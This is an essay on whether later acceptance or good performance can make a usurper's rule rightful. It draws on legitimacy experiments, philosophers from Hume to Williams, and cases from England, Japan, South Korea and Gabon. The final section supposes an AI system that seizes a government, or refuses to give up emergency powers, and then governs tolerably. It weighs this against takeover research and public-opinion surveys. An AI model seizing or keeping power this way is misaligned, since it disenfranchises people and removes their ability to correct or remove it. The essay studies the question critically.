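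Oligui may still be popular, since many Gabonese were glad to see the Bongos go, but he has made his popularity harder to judge. In June 2026 he gave his first state-of-the-nation address under the new constitution and, according to Ndong's *Gabon : Au Parlement, Brice Oligui Nguema affiche sa feuille de route* (2026), sidestepped criticism of his record on civil liberties. Médias24's *Au Gabon, l'hostilité croissante du pouvoir envers les voix critiques* describes a jailed opponent, suspended social networks and threats against critics. The anniversary of the coup, 30 August, is now a public holiday called Liberation Day, according to RFI's *Gabon* (2026). Gabonactu's *Fête de la Libération* (2026) reports that on the 2026 holiday the leader of a small party asked Oligui to free Alain-Claude Bilie-By-Nze, a former prime minister who had run against him in 2025.

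## Experiments on why people accept an authority

Polls cannot easily show why many Malians support their junta, because the possible causes all arrived at about the same time. Researchers can separate causes in an experiment by changing one thing at random, such as whether a group elects its leader or gets one by lottery, and keeping everything else the same. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from that one thing.

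Experiments are much less realistic than historical cases. Researchers cannot impose a government by force, or wait sixty years for everyone who remembers the old order to die. Most participants are students who take part for an hour and risk only a few dollars. An experiment can show that a cause affects what people think or do, but not that it was strong enough to matter in Yorkshire in 1070 or Gwangju in 1980.

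### Believing that a system is old

People might come to accept a system over time even if everyone remembered the earlier order, because they may treat a long history as a sign that a system is good. Blanchar and Eidelman (2013), in *Perceived system longevity increases system justification and the legitimacy of inequality*, tested this by changing how old a system seemed. In the first study, participants saw a timeline that placed the foundations of capitalism either earlier or later. Those who saw the earlier placement considered capitalism more legitimate and were more willing to justify the economic system. In the second, Indians and Americans read that India's caste system was either older or newer, and both groups judged it more legitimate when it seemed older.

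Generational replacement cannot explain these results, because the two versions went to people with the same mix of ages and memories. The Americans did not live under the caste system, so they had no need to make peace with it. They probably just assumed that anything so old must have some merit. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021) found in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality* that people who more readily equate long existence with goodness are also more likely to see inequality as legitimate.

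In these experiments, a few minutes of reading made a system seem older. A new ruler can try to get the same effect with a borrowed title, as Japan's new government did by invoking the emperor's divine ancestry. But nobody remembers anyone seizing power to found capitalism or the caste system, so age may help a government much less if everyone knows it began with a massacre.

Symbols of an old institution can also help an authority, though perhaps only where people already respect the institution. In *Losing, but Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson showed a nationally representative sample of Americans images of the Supreme Court's robes, gavel and temple-like building. Among people who had known little about the Court, the images strengthened the link between supporting it and going along with a ruling they disliked. This pattern would fit Japan in 1868, when the emperor's banner won over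 lords who already revered him.

### Rules that people voted for

It is hard to tell from history whether people obey a rule more readily because they chose it, since groups that choose a rule usually differ from groups that have to be forced. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students played a game on computers in anonymous groups of four, in changing pairs. If both players in a pair cooperated, each earned 50 points, worth a dollar. If both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10, so defecting earned a player more whatever the other did.

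After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to introduce a fine of 12 points for defecting against a cooperator. The computer randomly determined whether the vote would count. If the vote did not count, the computer randomly determined whether the fine would apply. The players then learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided this.

| Share cooperating in the first round with the fine | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed it |
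|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The difference among all players exaggerates the effect of choice because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters. Comparing people who voted the same way avoids this. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that, for the mix of voters in the groups that chose it, the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group chose it and by 36 points when the computer imposed it, making it about 40 per cent more effective when chosen.

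All of the first-round gain in cooperation came from people who had voted for the fine. Those who had voted against it cooperated no more after losing a vote than after the computer decided. They did cooperate more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters of the fine who cooperated.

The vote may have worked by changing what players expected of each other. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating under the fine earns an average of 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) points, and defecting earns 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Cooperating earns more only if *p* is above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. Players could be that confident of each other's cooperation only if they thought the group had committed itself to cooperating.

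Dal Bó and colleagues tested one version of this explanation with another 148 students. The computer usually imposed the fine, but some groups learned that at least two of their four members had voted for it. Supporters of the fine in those groups cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, so knowing how others had voted accounted for only about a fifth of the original gain. Deciding jointly may still help people coordinate in ways that news about the votes does not. *The Democracy Effect*, a follow-up paper, confirmed the gain in the 2010 data but found none in an experiment where people's earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. Choosing a rule may therefore matter most when people need to trust each other, and may not make them more obedient in general. Dal Bó and colleagues doubted whether their result applied to whole states.

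### An elected monitor in Uganda

Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, studied officials instead of rules. Their participants were 1,541 Ugandan farmers from 50 communities, who played in groups of about ten. In each round everyone received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally. *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman 2011) describes the design in detail.

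A third of the groups played six rounds with no punishment. The others picked one player as monitor after two rounds, some by lottery and some by secret ballot. A monitor could spend one coin to take three from a player whose contribution seemed too low, and earned nothing from higher contributions. Players contributed 15 per cent more with a lottery monitor than with no monitor, and 25 per cent more with an elected one. Electing the monitor instead of drawing lots thus raised contributions by about 9 per cent.

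This difference appeared in the first round after the selection, before any monitor had punished anyone, so stricter policing cannot have caused it. Players also responded more to punishment by an elected monitor, raising their next contribution by almost one coin, compared with about 0.6 after punishment by a lottery monitor. The farmers tended to elect richer and better-educated men, but in the lottery groups a monitor's wealth and education did not affect what others contributed. Grossman concludes that the election itself gave monitors more authority.

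A lottery is a fair way to choose a monitor, and nobody resents the winner for taking the job by force. Comparing elected monitors with those chosen by lottery therefore probably understates the gap in acceptance between an elected official and a usurper. An experiment in which one player could seize the monitor's post would be closer to a coup.

Real elections do not always bring the same gain. *Elections and Collective Action* found that electing clan chiefs in Liberia did not significantly improve most kinds of collective action. People contributed less to shared projects and took part in more protests and riots. Real elections have losing candidates with followers and grudges, which are much less likely in a secret ballot among ten strangers.

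An imposed rule can also work better than a chosen one. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into cooperative and uncooperative groups after watching them play. Uncooperative groups contributed a lot when the researchers imposed strict rules with high punishments, but not when the groups could vote on the rules. People may also hand over power willingly when they see that disorder is harming them. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could transfer their power to punish. Cooperative players who did not want to punish anyone gave theirs to players who did, and cooperation lasted. It broke down when everyone kept their own power. The Roman crowd that demanded a dictator during the famine of 22 BC may have reasoned similarly.

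### How the authority behaves

What an official stands to gain affects whether people help. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) describes an experiment in which an unelected authority could punish one "citizen" for contributing too little, and the other citizens could then help or hinder it. When citizens could see its decisions clearly, they helped an authority on a fixed salary more than one that kept the fines, even after the researchers allowed for the citizens' own financial interests. Hiding the decisions reduced support for the salaried authority only. *Punishment*, a review article, describes a similar result from Liberia, where leaders' punishments increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee. England's murder fine enriched the crown, an arrangement of the kind that lost support in these experiments.

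An authority can also lose support because of what it punishes. In *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, more than 500 people read about an authority that punished someone. Those who saw little wrong with the act considered the authority less legitimate and were less willing to obey it. By this reasoning, Park Chung-hee's decree against criticizing his constitution may have frightened his critics while making his government less acceptable to people who agreed with them.

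People seem to obey even harmful orders partly because they believe in the purpose. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks, and many continued to the highest voltage. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that the volunteers identified with the scientist and thought the work was worthwhile, rather than conforming blindly.

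Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine a flood after which the government handed out aid. The students rated the government as more legitimate if it gave aid according to need, if it let citizens have a say, and if they personally benefited. The experiment supports the view that a government's performance causes people to accept it, but suggests that people also care about how it makes decisions and whom else it helps.

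### Depending on an authority

The same experiment tested whether people think better of a government because they depend on it. The idea comes from system justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. The theory holds that people want to see their society as fair, so they tend to defend its arrangements, sometimes even when these harm them. People who depend heavily on an authority should feel this desire strongly, because it is uncomfortable to believe that someone unjust controls your life.

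Van der Toorn, in *The Legitimation of Inequality*, summarizes five studies that she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. Three were surveys, one of which questioned the same people more than once. One survey concerned the authorities managing a water shortage in California. In schools, politics and the law, people who depended more on an authority trusted it more and were more willing to defer to it. The surveys alone cannot show that dependence causes trust, since people may let themselves depend on an authority because they already trust it.

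The other two studies were experiments that varied how much participants depended on an authority. Those who depended on it more considered it more legitimate and were more willing to agree to its further requests. They also thought they had received better outcomes, although both groups' outcomes were identical.

*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports five more studies. In a representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money considered their supervisor more legitimate. In two experiments, making people feel powerless made them more willing to justify the social system, even after they had read explanations of racial, class and gender inequality that blamed the system. In another experiment, feeling powerless made people see the government as more legitimate.

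Mazepus and van Leeuwen found the opposite. Students who imagined depending on government aid after the flood considered the government less legitimate. An imagined flood may not create the feeling of dependence that the theory describes, or the effect may be stronger in the United States than in Europe. An earlier comparison found Hungarian employees less inclined than American ones to justify the system. Either way, the effect is not general enough to assume that dependence would help any given ruler.

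### Having no way out

People may also defend a system because they cannot leave it. Laurin, Shepherd and Kay tested this in three experiments in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*. Participants who read that their country was hard to leave defended its legitimacy more strongly, even on subjects unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women. Laurin thinks people who are stuck with something tend to see it as positively as they can, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System*.

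One of these experiments had only 28 participants, all Canadian women, and half of them read that moving abroad would be difficult. In a simple comparison of two groups of 14, the averages must differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is a large difference in psychology. An experiment this small will usually miss a modest effect, and if it does find a significant one, the estimate will probably be too large.

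Another kind of entrapment has the opposite effect. In three studies, Day and Fiske (2017, *Movin' on Up?*) found that people who read that few Americans move up or down the social ladder became less willing to defend the system. The two findings are compatible, because low mobility is also evidence that hard work isn't rewarded as promised, whereas a closed border isn't evidence of how fairly people inside it are treated.

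Laurin later looked for the same tendency outside the laboratory, in three changes that people knew were coming. San Francisco residents viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. The pattern was similar for a smoking ban in Ontario and for Donald Trump's first inauguration. The changes had hardly had time to show results, so performance is an unlikely explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that this shift is stronger on some issues than on others. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognized them in 1973, but opinion moved less after the Court legalized same-sex marriage.

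These studies suggest that a new government might gain a little acceptance simply because it is now in place. But the changes in these studies were all lawful and killed no one. The English revolts that began in 1067 show that a serious grievance can easily outweigh such a small gain.

### Whether the disadvantaged defend the system

A stronger version of system justification theory predicts that people at the bottom of society will sometimes consider it more legitimate than people at the top do, on the grounds that they have the most discomfort to explain away. Jost and colleagues reported some support for this in American surveys in 2003. Ten years later, the psychologist Mark Brandt checked much larger surveys from the United States and other countries. He found that income, education and social class mostly had little relation to trust in authorities, or a relation that the theory did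 not predict.

*Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020) tested the prediction on 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in society considered the system more legitimate, as self-interest would suggest. The researchers also looked for conditions that might reverse this pattern, such as a strong belief in social mobility. Some weakened it, but none reversed it.

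*Does Inequality Beget Inequality?* (2020) tested the related prediction that people feel a greater need to justify a system when they learn that it is more unequal, and also found no evidence for it.

Some apparent support for a system may be criticism of it. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that low-status Americans endorsed national ideals mainly because they wanted the country to live up to them, and that they were more likely than high-status Americans to notice that it did not. Japanese petitioners in the 1870s similarly quoted the government's own promise of public discussion when they demanded an assembly.

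These results do not refute the whole theory, because poor people might consider a system less fair than rich people do but still fairer than they would if they felt no need to justify it. Comparing rich and poor cannot test this, but it does show that any such need is usually too weak to cancel out the effect of being badly off. A ruler therefore cannot count on the people he has harmed to become his supporters.

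### Why being trapped is a poor reason to approve

The benefit of letting people choose an authority is the best supported of these findings, at least for small groups. It appeared in decisions involving real money, among both American students and Ugandan farmers. The effect of fairness on people's judgements is also well supported. The evidence that people see older systems as more legitimate is promising, but it comes from systems with no usurper whom people remembered. The effects of depending on an authority and of being unable to leave it are less certain, because some of the samples were small and a large experiment on dependence found the opposite effect.

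If dependence and lack of exit do raise approval, they do so without giving people better reasons to approve. In van der Toorn's experiments, the authority gave both groups the same outcomes. In Laurin's, Canada was the same whichever paragraph people had read. Someone who learns that the border is closed learns nothing about how the government took power, how it treats people elsewhere in the country or whether it keeps its word. But a low opinion of the government becomes harder to live with, because the person can no longer act on it by leaving. Thinking better of the government brings some relief, and would do so just as much if the government were worse.

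Dependence can sometimes give people a real reason to support an authority. In a drought, a farmer who relies on the water authority has good reason to want everyone to obey it, since otherwise the water may run out. But this reason would apply equally to any other body that could share out the water.

A list experiment can expose preference falsification, in which people hide their views. People who have persuaded themselves that a government is fair are harder to detect, because they will give the same answer however well the researcher protects their anonymity. Experiments cannot settle the moral question of whether such sincere belief could help make a government's rule rightful.

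A better test is what people do once they can leave. The Berlin Wall closed the last easy route out of East Germany in August 1961, which gave its citizens 28 years to come to accept their government. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left within weeks, and growing crowds demonstrated at home. Other things had also changed, and above all the Soviet Union had become less willing to send troops. Still, any approval the Wall had produced did not last long once people could leave.

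## Arguments about whether later acceptance makes rule rightful

Suppose that by 1200 every free person in England believed that the king had a right to rule. The king held his throne because William I had won a battle in 1066. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief, or the long period of order that accompanied it, could have given William's descendants a right that William lacked.

### Long possession and public interest

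David Hume made the best-known case that later acceptance can make rule rightful. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, he wrote that almost all governments "have been founded originally, either on usurpation or conquest, or both". If a violent start ruled out any later right to rule, hardly any government would have one, and he thought that conclusion absurd.

Hume argues partly that people at first obey a new government out of fear, but gradually get used to it and come to see the usurper's family as their lawful rulers. They consent because they think long possession has already given the family its title, independently of their consent. In *Of the objects of allegiance*, a chapter of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume judged that a century is barely enough to remove people's doubts about an entirely new government. He also noticed that people grant a ruler a title retrospectively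 when others succeed him. They regarded Julius Caesar as the first emperor because others ruled after him, but called Sulla, whose claim was no worse, a tyrant.

Historical evidence only partly supports the claim that the passage of time produces acceptance. The English and Normans took about a century to merge, but Roman crowds were demanding more power for Augustus within ten years of Actium. Acceptance can also be lost, as when Winstanley revived the grievance against William's conquest after nearly six centuries.

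Hume gives a separate argument for his moral claim that people have a duty to obey such governments. He reasons that society cannot survive without government, and that government is useless unless people obey it, so everyone has an interest in general obedience. But if each person obeyed only the ruler who seemed best for the public, they would never agree on one. They need a way to settle whom to obey without judging the candidates' merits, and long possession provides it because custom has already attached them to one family. In Hume's account, public interest creates the duty to obey, and custom determines which ruler people owe it to. The duty lapses under grievous tyranny.

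Hume's argument can support obedience to new rulers as well as old ones. Where no ruler has long possession, Hume lets present possession take its place, and he thought most Roman emperors had no better title. The duty to obey depends on how much harm a change of rulers would do, which limits the argument as a defense of old regimes. Hume assumed that revolutions bring bloodshed, but a country with working elections can replace its rulers peacefully. A usurper can also strengthen the case for obeying him by destroying every institution that could replace him, though this is not a plausible way to gain a right to rule.

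Hume believes that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions, so if nearly everyone thinks a ruler has a title to rule, he takes that as strong evidence that the ruler has one. But he also imagines a usurper whose troops are so well placed that nobody murmurs against him for ten or twelve years, and he denies that people who privately hate this usurper have consented to his rule. He says much less about people who stopped hating such a ruler because the ruler controlled what they heard.

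### Consent at the point of a sword

John Locke argues in the *Second Treatise* (1690) that the passage of time does not make an unjust conqueror's rule rightful. He compares such a conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and, with a dagger at the owner's throat, makes him sign the house away. The robber gains no right to the house, and if the owner cannot get justice, his son may keep seeking it. The conquered have no court to appeal to, but they and their descendants may fight for their freedom whenever they are able. Locke thought the Greek Christians, for example, could justly throw off Turkish rule, although it had lasted for more than two centuries.

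Locke argued that even a conqueror with a just cause gains power only over those who fought against him or helped others do so, and never over their children. He used this to attack the claim that English kings had absolute power because of the Norman Conquest. At most, William could have gained power over the Saxons and Britons. The Normans who came with him remained free, and so did their descendants. Since the law no longer distinguished between Normans and the people they had conquered, any English person could claim Norman ancestors, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

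Locke calls usurpation a kind of domestic conquest and argues that a usurper has no title until the people are free to consent to his rule and have done so. He holds that the descendants of a conquered people can freely consent only if they have full liberty to choose their government or, at least, settled laws to which they or their representatives have freely agreed. They must also have property that nobody can take without their consent.

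In South Korea, Park Chung-hee's Yushin constitution officially won 91.5 per cent of the vote in a 1972 referendum, and the democratic constitution won about 93 per cent in October 1987. Despite the similar results, only the second vote comes close to what Locke required, because nobody could campaign against the first constitution.

Hume objected that people almost never give consent of this kind. Locke had argued elsewhere in the *Second Treatise* that anyone who lives in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws. Hume replied that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language cannot simply leave. He compared Locke's argument to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

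Hume's ship analogy works well against tacit consent, but it also weakens his own position. If staying aboard is not consent, a population's failure to flee or rebel cannot support a usurper's claim to rule either. The rarity of free consent also does not show that something else can make rule rightful, because perhaps most governments in 1748 had no right to rule.

### Reasons to obey a ruler who has no title

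Immanuel Kant agreed with Locke that a usurper does wrong, but disagreed about what the usurper's subjects should do afterward. According to *Kant on ethics and politics*, he rejected revolution but held that once a revolutionary government has established itself, citizens should obey it and not try to restore the old one. Kant wrote much of his political philosophy after the French Revolution began in 1789, so this was a practical question about France.

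Kant argued that people's rights are never secure without a common law and someone to enforce it, so everyone has a duty to live under a state. Overthrowing a government destroys that lawful condition, even if the government itself came to power by revolt. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he warned subjects not to investigate the origins of their government in order to act on what they find. But he also thought that a deposed monarch kept his claim to the throne, because the revolt against him had been unjust. Subjects must therefore obey the new rulers even if those rulers had no right to take power. This duty begins at once and does not depend on the passage of time or on popular opinion.

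Prosperity does not make rule rightful either. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant opposed any government that treats its subjects like children and makes them happy in the way it thinks best. On this view, Park Chung-hee's steel mills would have added nothing to his authority, though his suppression of disorder might have.

A. John Simmons thinks Kant's argument has a gap. His *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one. A state is justified if it is morally acceptable and people are better off with it than without any state. It is legitimate if it has a right to impose duties on particular people, to be obeyed by them, and to coerce them if they refuse. Legitimacy in this sense is close to what rightful authority means here.

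Simmons compares a state to a business. A company may be efficient, generous and good for the town, but this doesn't give it a right to enrol someone as a customer and send them a bill. That right requires some prior interaction between the company and that person. Similarly, a state's benefits can make it good to have without giving it a right to rule any particular person. In discussing Robert Nozick's theory, Simmons observes that a state imposed entirely by force could protect everyone in its territory and still lack legitimacy.

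Kant does not show that a duty to live under some state entails a duty to obey this particular one. A general duty to support just institutions does not establish that either. Simmons points out that if I must pay taxes because just states deserve support, I might do more good by sending the money to a needier just state abroad.

Simmons's distinction also limits what Hume's argument can establish. Suppose mutineers kill a ship's captain and then a storm hits. The passengers have strong reasons to follow the mutineers' orders, since nobody else can sail the ship and anyone who disobeys puts the others in danger. But this does not give the mutineers a right to keep the ship once it reaches port. The need for public order can likewise oblige people to obey a usurper for the time being without giving him a right to remain in power.

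The difficulty with Simmons's standard is that almost every state fails it, since few people anywhere have freely consented to be governed. Simmons accepts that existing states generally lack legitimacy. He does allow that a state can be legitimate towards some of its subjects and not others, so a state that many people have freely joined has a better claim to rule than one that nobody has. Still, if Denmark and Park's South Korea both lack a full right to rule, most of the difference between them must be something other than legitimacy as he defines it.

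### Why a coup is harder to legitimate than a revolution

Beetham avoids this result by judging a government against its own society's standards instead of universal ones. On his account, power must follow established rules, shared beliefs must justify those rules, and people must visibly consent. Each of these conditions can fail separately. A general who seizes power breaks the rules. Rules can also lose the support of shared beliefs even if nobody breaks them. Beetham's example is Britain's electoral system, which gave parties seats out of proportion to their votes in a society that believed in representation. People can also publicly withdraw their consent, for instance through mass demonstrations.

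Revolutions and coups both begin by breaking the rules, but Beetham thinks revolutionary governments can establish their legitimacy more easily than governments formed by coup. They usually bring a new principle to justify their rule, such as the leading role of a party or of the clergy. The crowds who joined the revolution also showed their consent by taking part, and the government can keep organizing mass participation afterwards. Atatürk's republic, with its assembly and its war of national liberation, had some of these advantages.

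Beetham compares legitimacy to a tripod and says that military rule stands on only one leg, its performance. Any serious failure therefore discredits the whole system, so juntas look for dramatic successes or return to elections. Argentina's generals sought such a success in 1982 by invading the Falkland Islands, and lost power after losing the war. Beetham argues that a junta can have at most temporary legitimacy while it resolves an emergency, as a dictator did in the Roman Republic.

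These conditions help explain why Park kept holding votes, but they cannot settle whether a government has a right to rule. Beetham himself presents them as tools of social science. He counts mass rallies as consent even when a ruling party organizes them, and oaths whatever the motive for swearing them. By that standard, the signature Locke's robber forces from his victim would count as consent too. A government that controls the schools may also be able to create the shared beliefs that the second condition requires.

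### Acceptance that the ruler has produced

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Bernard Williams (2005) tries to say when acceptance should be disregarded. He begins with what he calls the first political question, which is how to secure order, protection and trust. A state that answers it by terrorizing some of its subjects has become part of the problem it was meant to solve. If it claims that these people would be wrong to fight back, it owes them a justification other than its success in dominating them. Ancient Sparta made no such claim on the helots, the people it held in servitude. Its officials treated them as enemies and at one time declared war on them whenever new officials took office.

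A state could try to meet this demand by training its subjects to accept whatever justification it offers. Williams rules this out with his "critical theory principle", under which acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it. Simmons similarly objects to defining legitimacy by people's beliefs, because states could then increase their legitimacy through indoctrination.

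The principle goes further than a warning about preference falsification, because it applies even to sincere approval. It also explains what would be wrong with relying on approval that comes from dependence or from having no way out. But it only rules out using such approval to justify rule, so a ruler whose subjects have been indoctrinated might still have a right to rule on some other ground.

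Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle fits badly with the rest of Williams's theory. Williams wanted to derive standards for politics from political life itself, whereas Aytac thinks the principle tests how people came to hold their beliefs. That may be a problem for Williams, but someone who does not share his wider aims can still use the principle.

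### The test applied to Meiji Japan

Japan's government after 1868 did much to produce the acceptance it later enjoyed. From 1890, for example, its schools taught the Imperial Rescript on Education. Those who doubted the official account could lose their jobs. Uchimura Kanzō, a Christian teacher, had to leave his school in 1891 after failing to bow deeply enough to a copy of the Rescript signed by the emperor. The historian Kume Kunitake lost his university post in 1892 after writing that Shinto was a survival of an ancient cult of heaven.

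Under this principle, some people's acceptance counts for more than others'. Many lords and samurai revered the emperor before the new government existed, so the government cannot have produced their reverence, although it benefited from it. The petitioners who asked for a national assembly around 1880 criticized the ministers openly, which suggests some independence, but they could not safely have rejected the emperor. The acceptance of pupils who grew up after 1890 should count for least, because the state taught them that the emperor deserved their loyalty and punished people who might have told them otherwise.

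Events after 1945 allow a partial check of this. The occupation authorities stopped the old moral instruction, and the Diet withdrew the Rescript in 1948. Since then, large majorities in polls, including people who never studied the Rescript, have supported the emperor as a symbol. No comparable support has appeared for the 1889 constitution. Affection for the emperor evidently did not depend on continued coercion, though loyalty to the regime built around him probably did. But schooling may also have shaped these later opinions, since the textbooks that replaced the old ones taught the new constitution.

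### Whether any belief could pass

One objection is that Swedes and Canadians also learn to value their form of government in schools that the state runs or regulates, as their parents did. If acceptance counts only when no power has shaped it, then no acceptance counts, and the principle cannot be used to distinguish Sweden from North Korea.

Williams acknowledges that the difficulty lies in deciding what "produced by" means. He grants that everyone's political convictions are largely products of history, but he does not think this is a reason to abandon them. He also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, which suggests treating influence the same way.

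Some invented numbers illustrate how a difference of degree could matter. Suppose a government controls schools and newspapers so thoroughly that 90 in 100 people would accept it whether it treated them well or badly. If an observer starts out thinking good and bad treatment equally likely, then hears that a randomly chosen citizen accepts the government, the probability of good treatment stays at 90/(90 + 90), or 50 per cent.

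In a second country, where people can criticise the government openly, suppose 80 in 100 would accept a government that treated them well and 30 in 100 would accept one that treated them badly. If good and bad treatment were equally likely at the outset, one citizen's acceptance would raise the probability of good treatment from 50 per cent to 80/(80 + 30), or 73 per cent. If partial censorship led 60 in 100 to accept bad treatment, that probability would be 57 per cent. The state has shaped opinion in all three situations, but acceptance is better evidence of good treatment when it depends more on how the government behaves.

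Acceptance can also matter as permission. A surgeon who is confident in an operation still needs the patient's agreement to go ahead. But her agreement does not give permission if the surgeon threatened her or hid the existence of another treatment. In politics, free criticism and independent sources let people find out what they are agreeing to, and real alternatives let them refuse. Williams says that citizens need free speech to know whether the state is meeting its basic obligation to justify itself.

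Beetham gives another reason to think that control over opinion comes in degrees. He compares people to a sieve more than a sponge, because they check what they hear against their own experience. Governments with almost total control of information have sometimes found that nobody believes them. But experience can also mislead. If a society excludes a group from education and public office, the group's members may lack the skills for office, which then seems to justify excluding them. Beetham therefore gives special importance to equal opportunity and popular sovereignty, because these principles let people challenge the arrangements that formed them.

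None of this gives an exact threshold, and people will disagree about whether a country has enough rival sources if a few rich families own all its newspapers. But a person who has heard the government's critics, could safely join them and still accepts the government is in a different position from a pupil in Japan in 1900, even though teachers influenced both.

### Conditions for acceptance that counts

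These arguments suggest that later acceptance carries moral weight to the extent that a government meets five conditions:

- People know how it took power and can condemn the seizure, the founder and the present rulers without being punished.
- They have schools, newspapers or other sources of information that the government does not control, and have had them long enough for a generation to grow up hearing rival views.
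- They can remove the rulers and change the regime at a tolerable cost, and the rulers would obey the result.
- Acceptance extends to the groups that lost most from the seizure or still have the least power, since the state claims authority over them too.
- People accept the government's right to rule, and would not withdraw this as soon as their rewards stopped.

The third condition draws most on Locke. The fourth follows Williams, who requires a justification for each subject. It cannot require unanimous acceptance, because every state would then fail it, as every state fails Simmons's standard. Hume's argument still gives a reason to keep order while a country works towards these conditions.

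Meeting these conditions would make a government's rule rightful only from then on. It would not make the original seizure right or cancel what the government owes to its victims.

Of the five cases, South Korea since 1987 comes closest to meeting these conditions, but the government its people have accepted under them is the democratic republic, not Park's. His government did not meet the first or third condition after 1972, and his approval in polls today is mostly a judgement of his record. Turkish voters in 1950 could remove the founding party but could not campaign to bring back the sultan, so they met the third condition only in part. William I and Augustus met none of the first three. In each country the acceptance that counts most came, if at all, after the founder or his heirs could lose power peacefully.

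## Whether time and performance would win acceptance for an AI that seized power

Every ruler discussed so far was a human who needed other people to fight for him and pay him taxes, and who eventually lost power or died. An AI that took over a government might not need anyone's help and would not have to die. Time and good results helped some human usurpers win acceptance, but they could work quite differently for an AI.

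### What would count as a seizure

The AI system considered here takes governing power without lawful authority and then governs tolerably well. It keeps the peace, runs the hospitals, pays the pensions and does not terrorize anyone. This is a generous assumption, since many researchers expect an AI takeover to be catastrophic. But if people would not accept a tolerable AI ruler, they would be unlikely to accept a worse one.

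In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops. A tolerable AI government would not incapacitate people, but it would still disenfranchise them. It would probably dominate them too, because it could act against their interests whenever it chose.

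Some related cases differ from an AI seizing power for itself. If a general or a company's executives used AI to seize power, the ruler would still be a person with rivals and a limited lifespan, and the histories of William I and Park Chung-hee would apply fairly directly. If a parliament asked an AI to set tax rates and could take the job back, nobody would have seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route, in which institutions replace people with AI one task at a time until humans have lost their influence, although no AI ever set out to gain power. These cases could also overlap. For example, an AI that a government lawfully appointed during an emergency might refuse to give up its powers afterwards.

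No AI has seized a government, so the argument has to rely on analogies. Human usurpers show how people respond to a seizure of power, but not how they respond to a ruler that isn't human. Surveys and experiments on AI in government test responses to AI, but in nearly all of them lawful authorities chose to use it.

### Good results from a decision-maker nobody elected

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an early test of whether people care who makes a decision when the result is the same. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, but one group read that EU politicians decide the budget alone, another that an AI system would decide it alone, and a third that an AI system would propose it and politicians would pass it.

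People gave the lowest ratings to the AI deciding alone. Compared with politicians deciding alone, they thought it gave citizens less say, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and they rated the process less fair and the decision less acceptable, by about a third of a point each. They also thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals when the AI chose it. When politicians had the final word, ratings for fairness, results and acceptance were about the same as for politicians alone.

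So people expected worse results because of who had decided, rather than simply weighing good results against the lack of an elected decision-maker. However, the differences were modest, the panel was not representative, and AI was far less capable in 2019 than it is now.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports similar results from an experiment in which 1,198 people each judged the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read only about its efficiency. Others read that AI decisions can be hard to understand or challenge, or that a government that depends on AI may be unable to go back. Reading only about efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control, and both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed the risks. People wanted the government to use less AI in 49 per cent of responses and more in 19 per cent. The risk of being unable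 to go back would become a certainty if an AI seized power.

Familiarity with better AI has not automatically made people more accepting of it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed Swiss residents before and after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 about AI deciding matters such as loans, hiring and release from prison. The share who found this completely unacceptable rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

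The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveys people in about 70 countries about their views on AI in a series called Global Dialogues. The ninth round had 1,103 participants.

| Statement or preference | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| I would most like an AI to make community decisions on my behalf | 3.7% |
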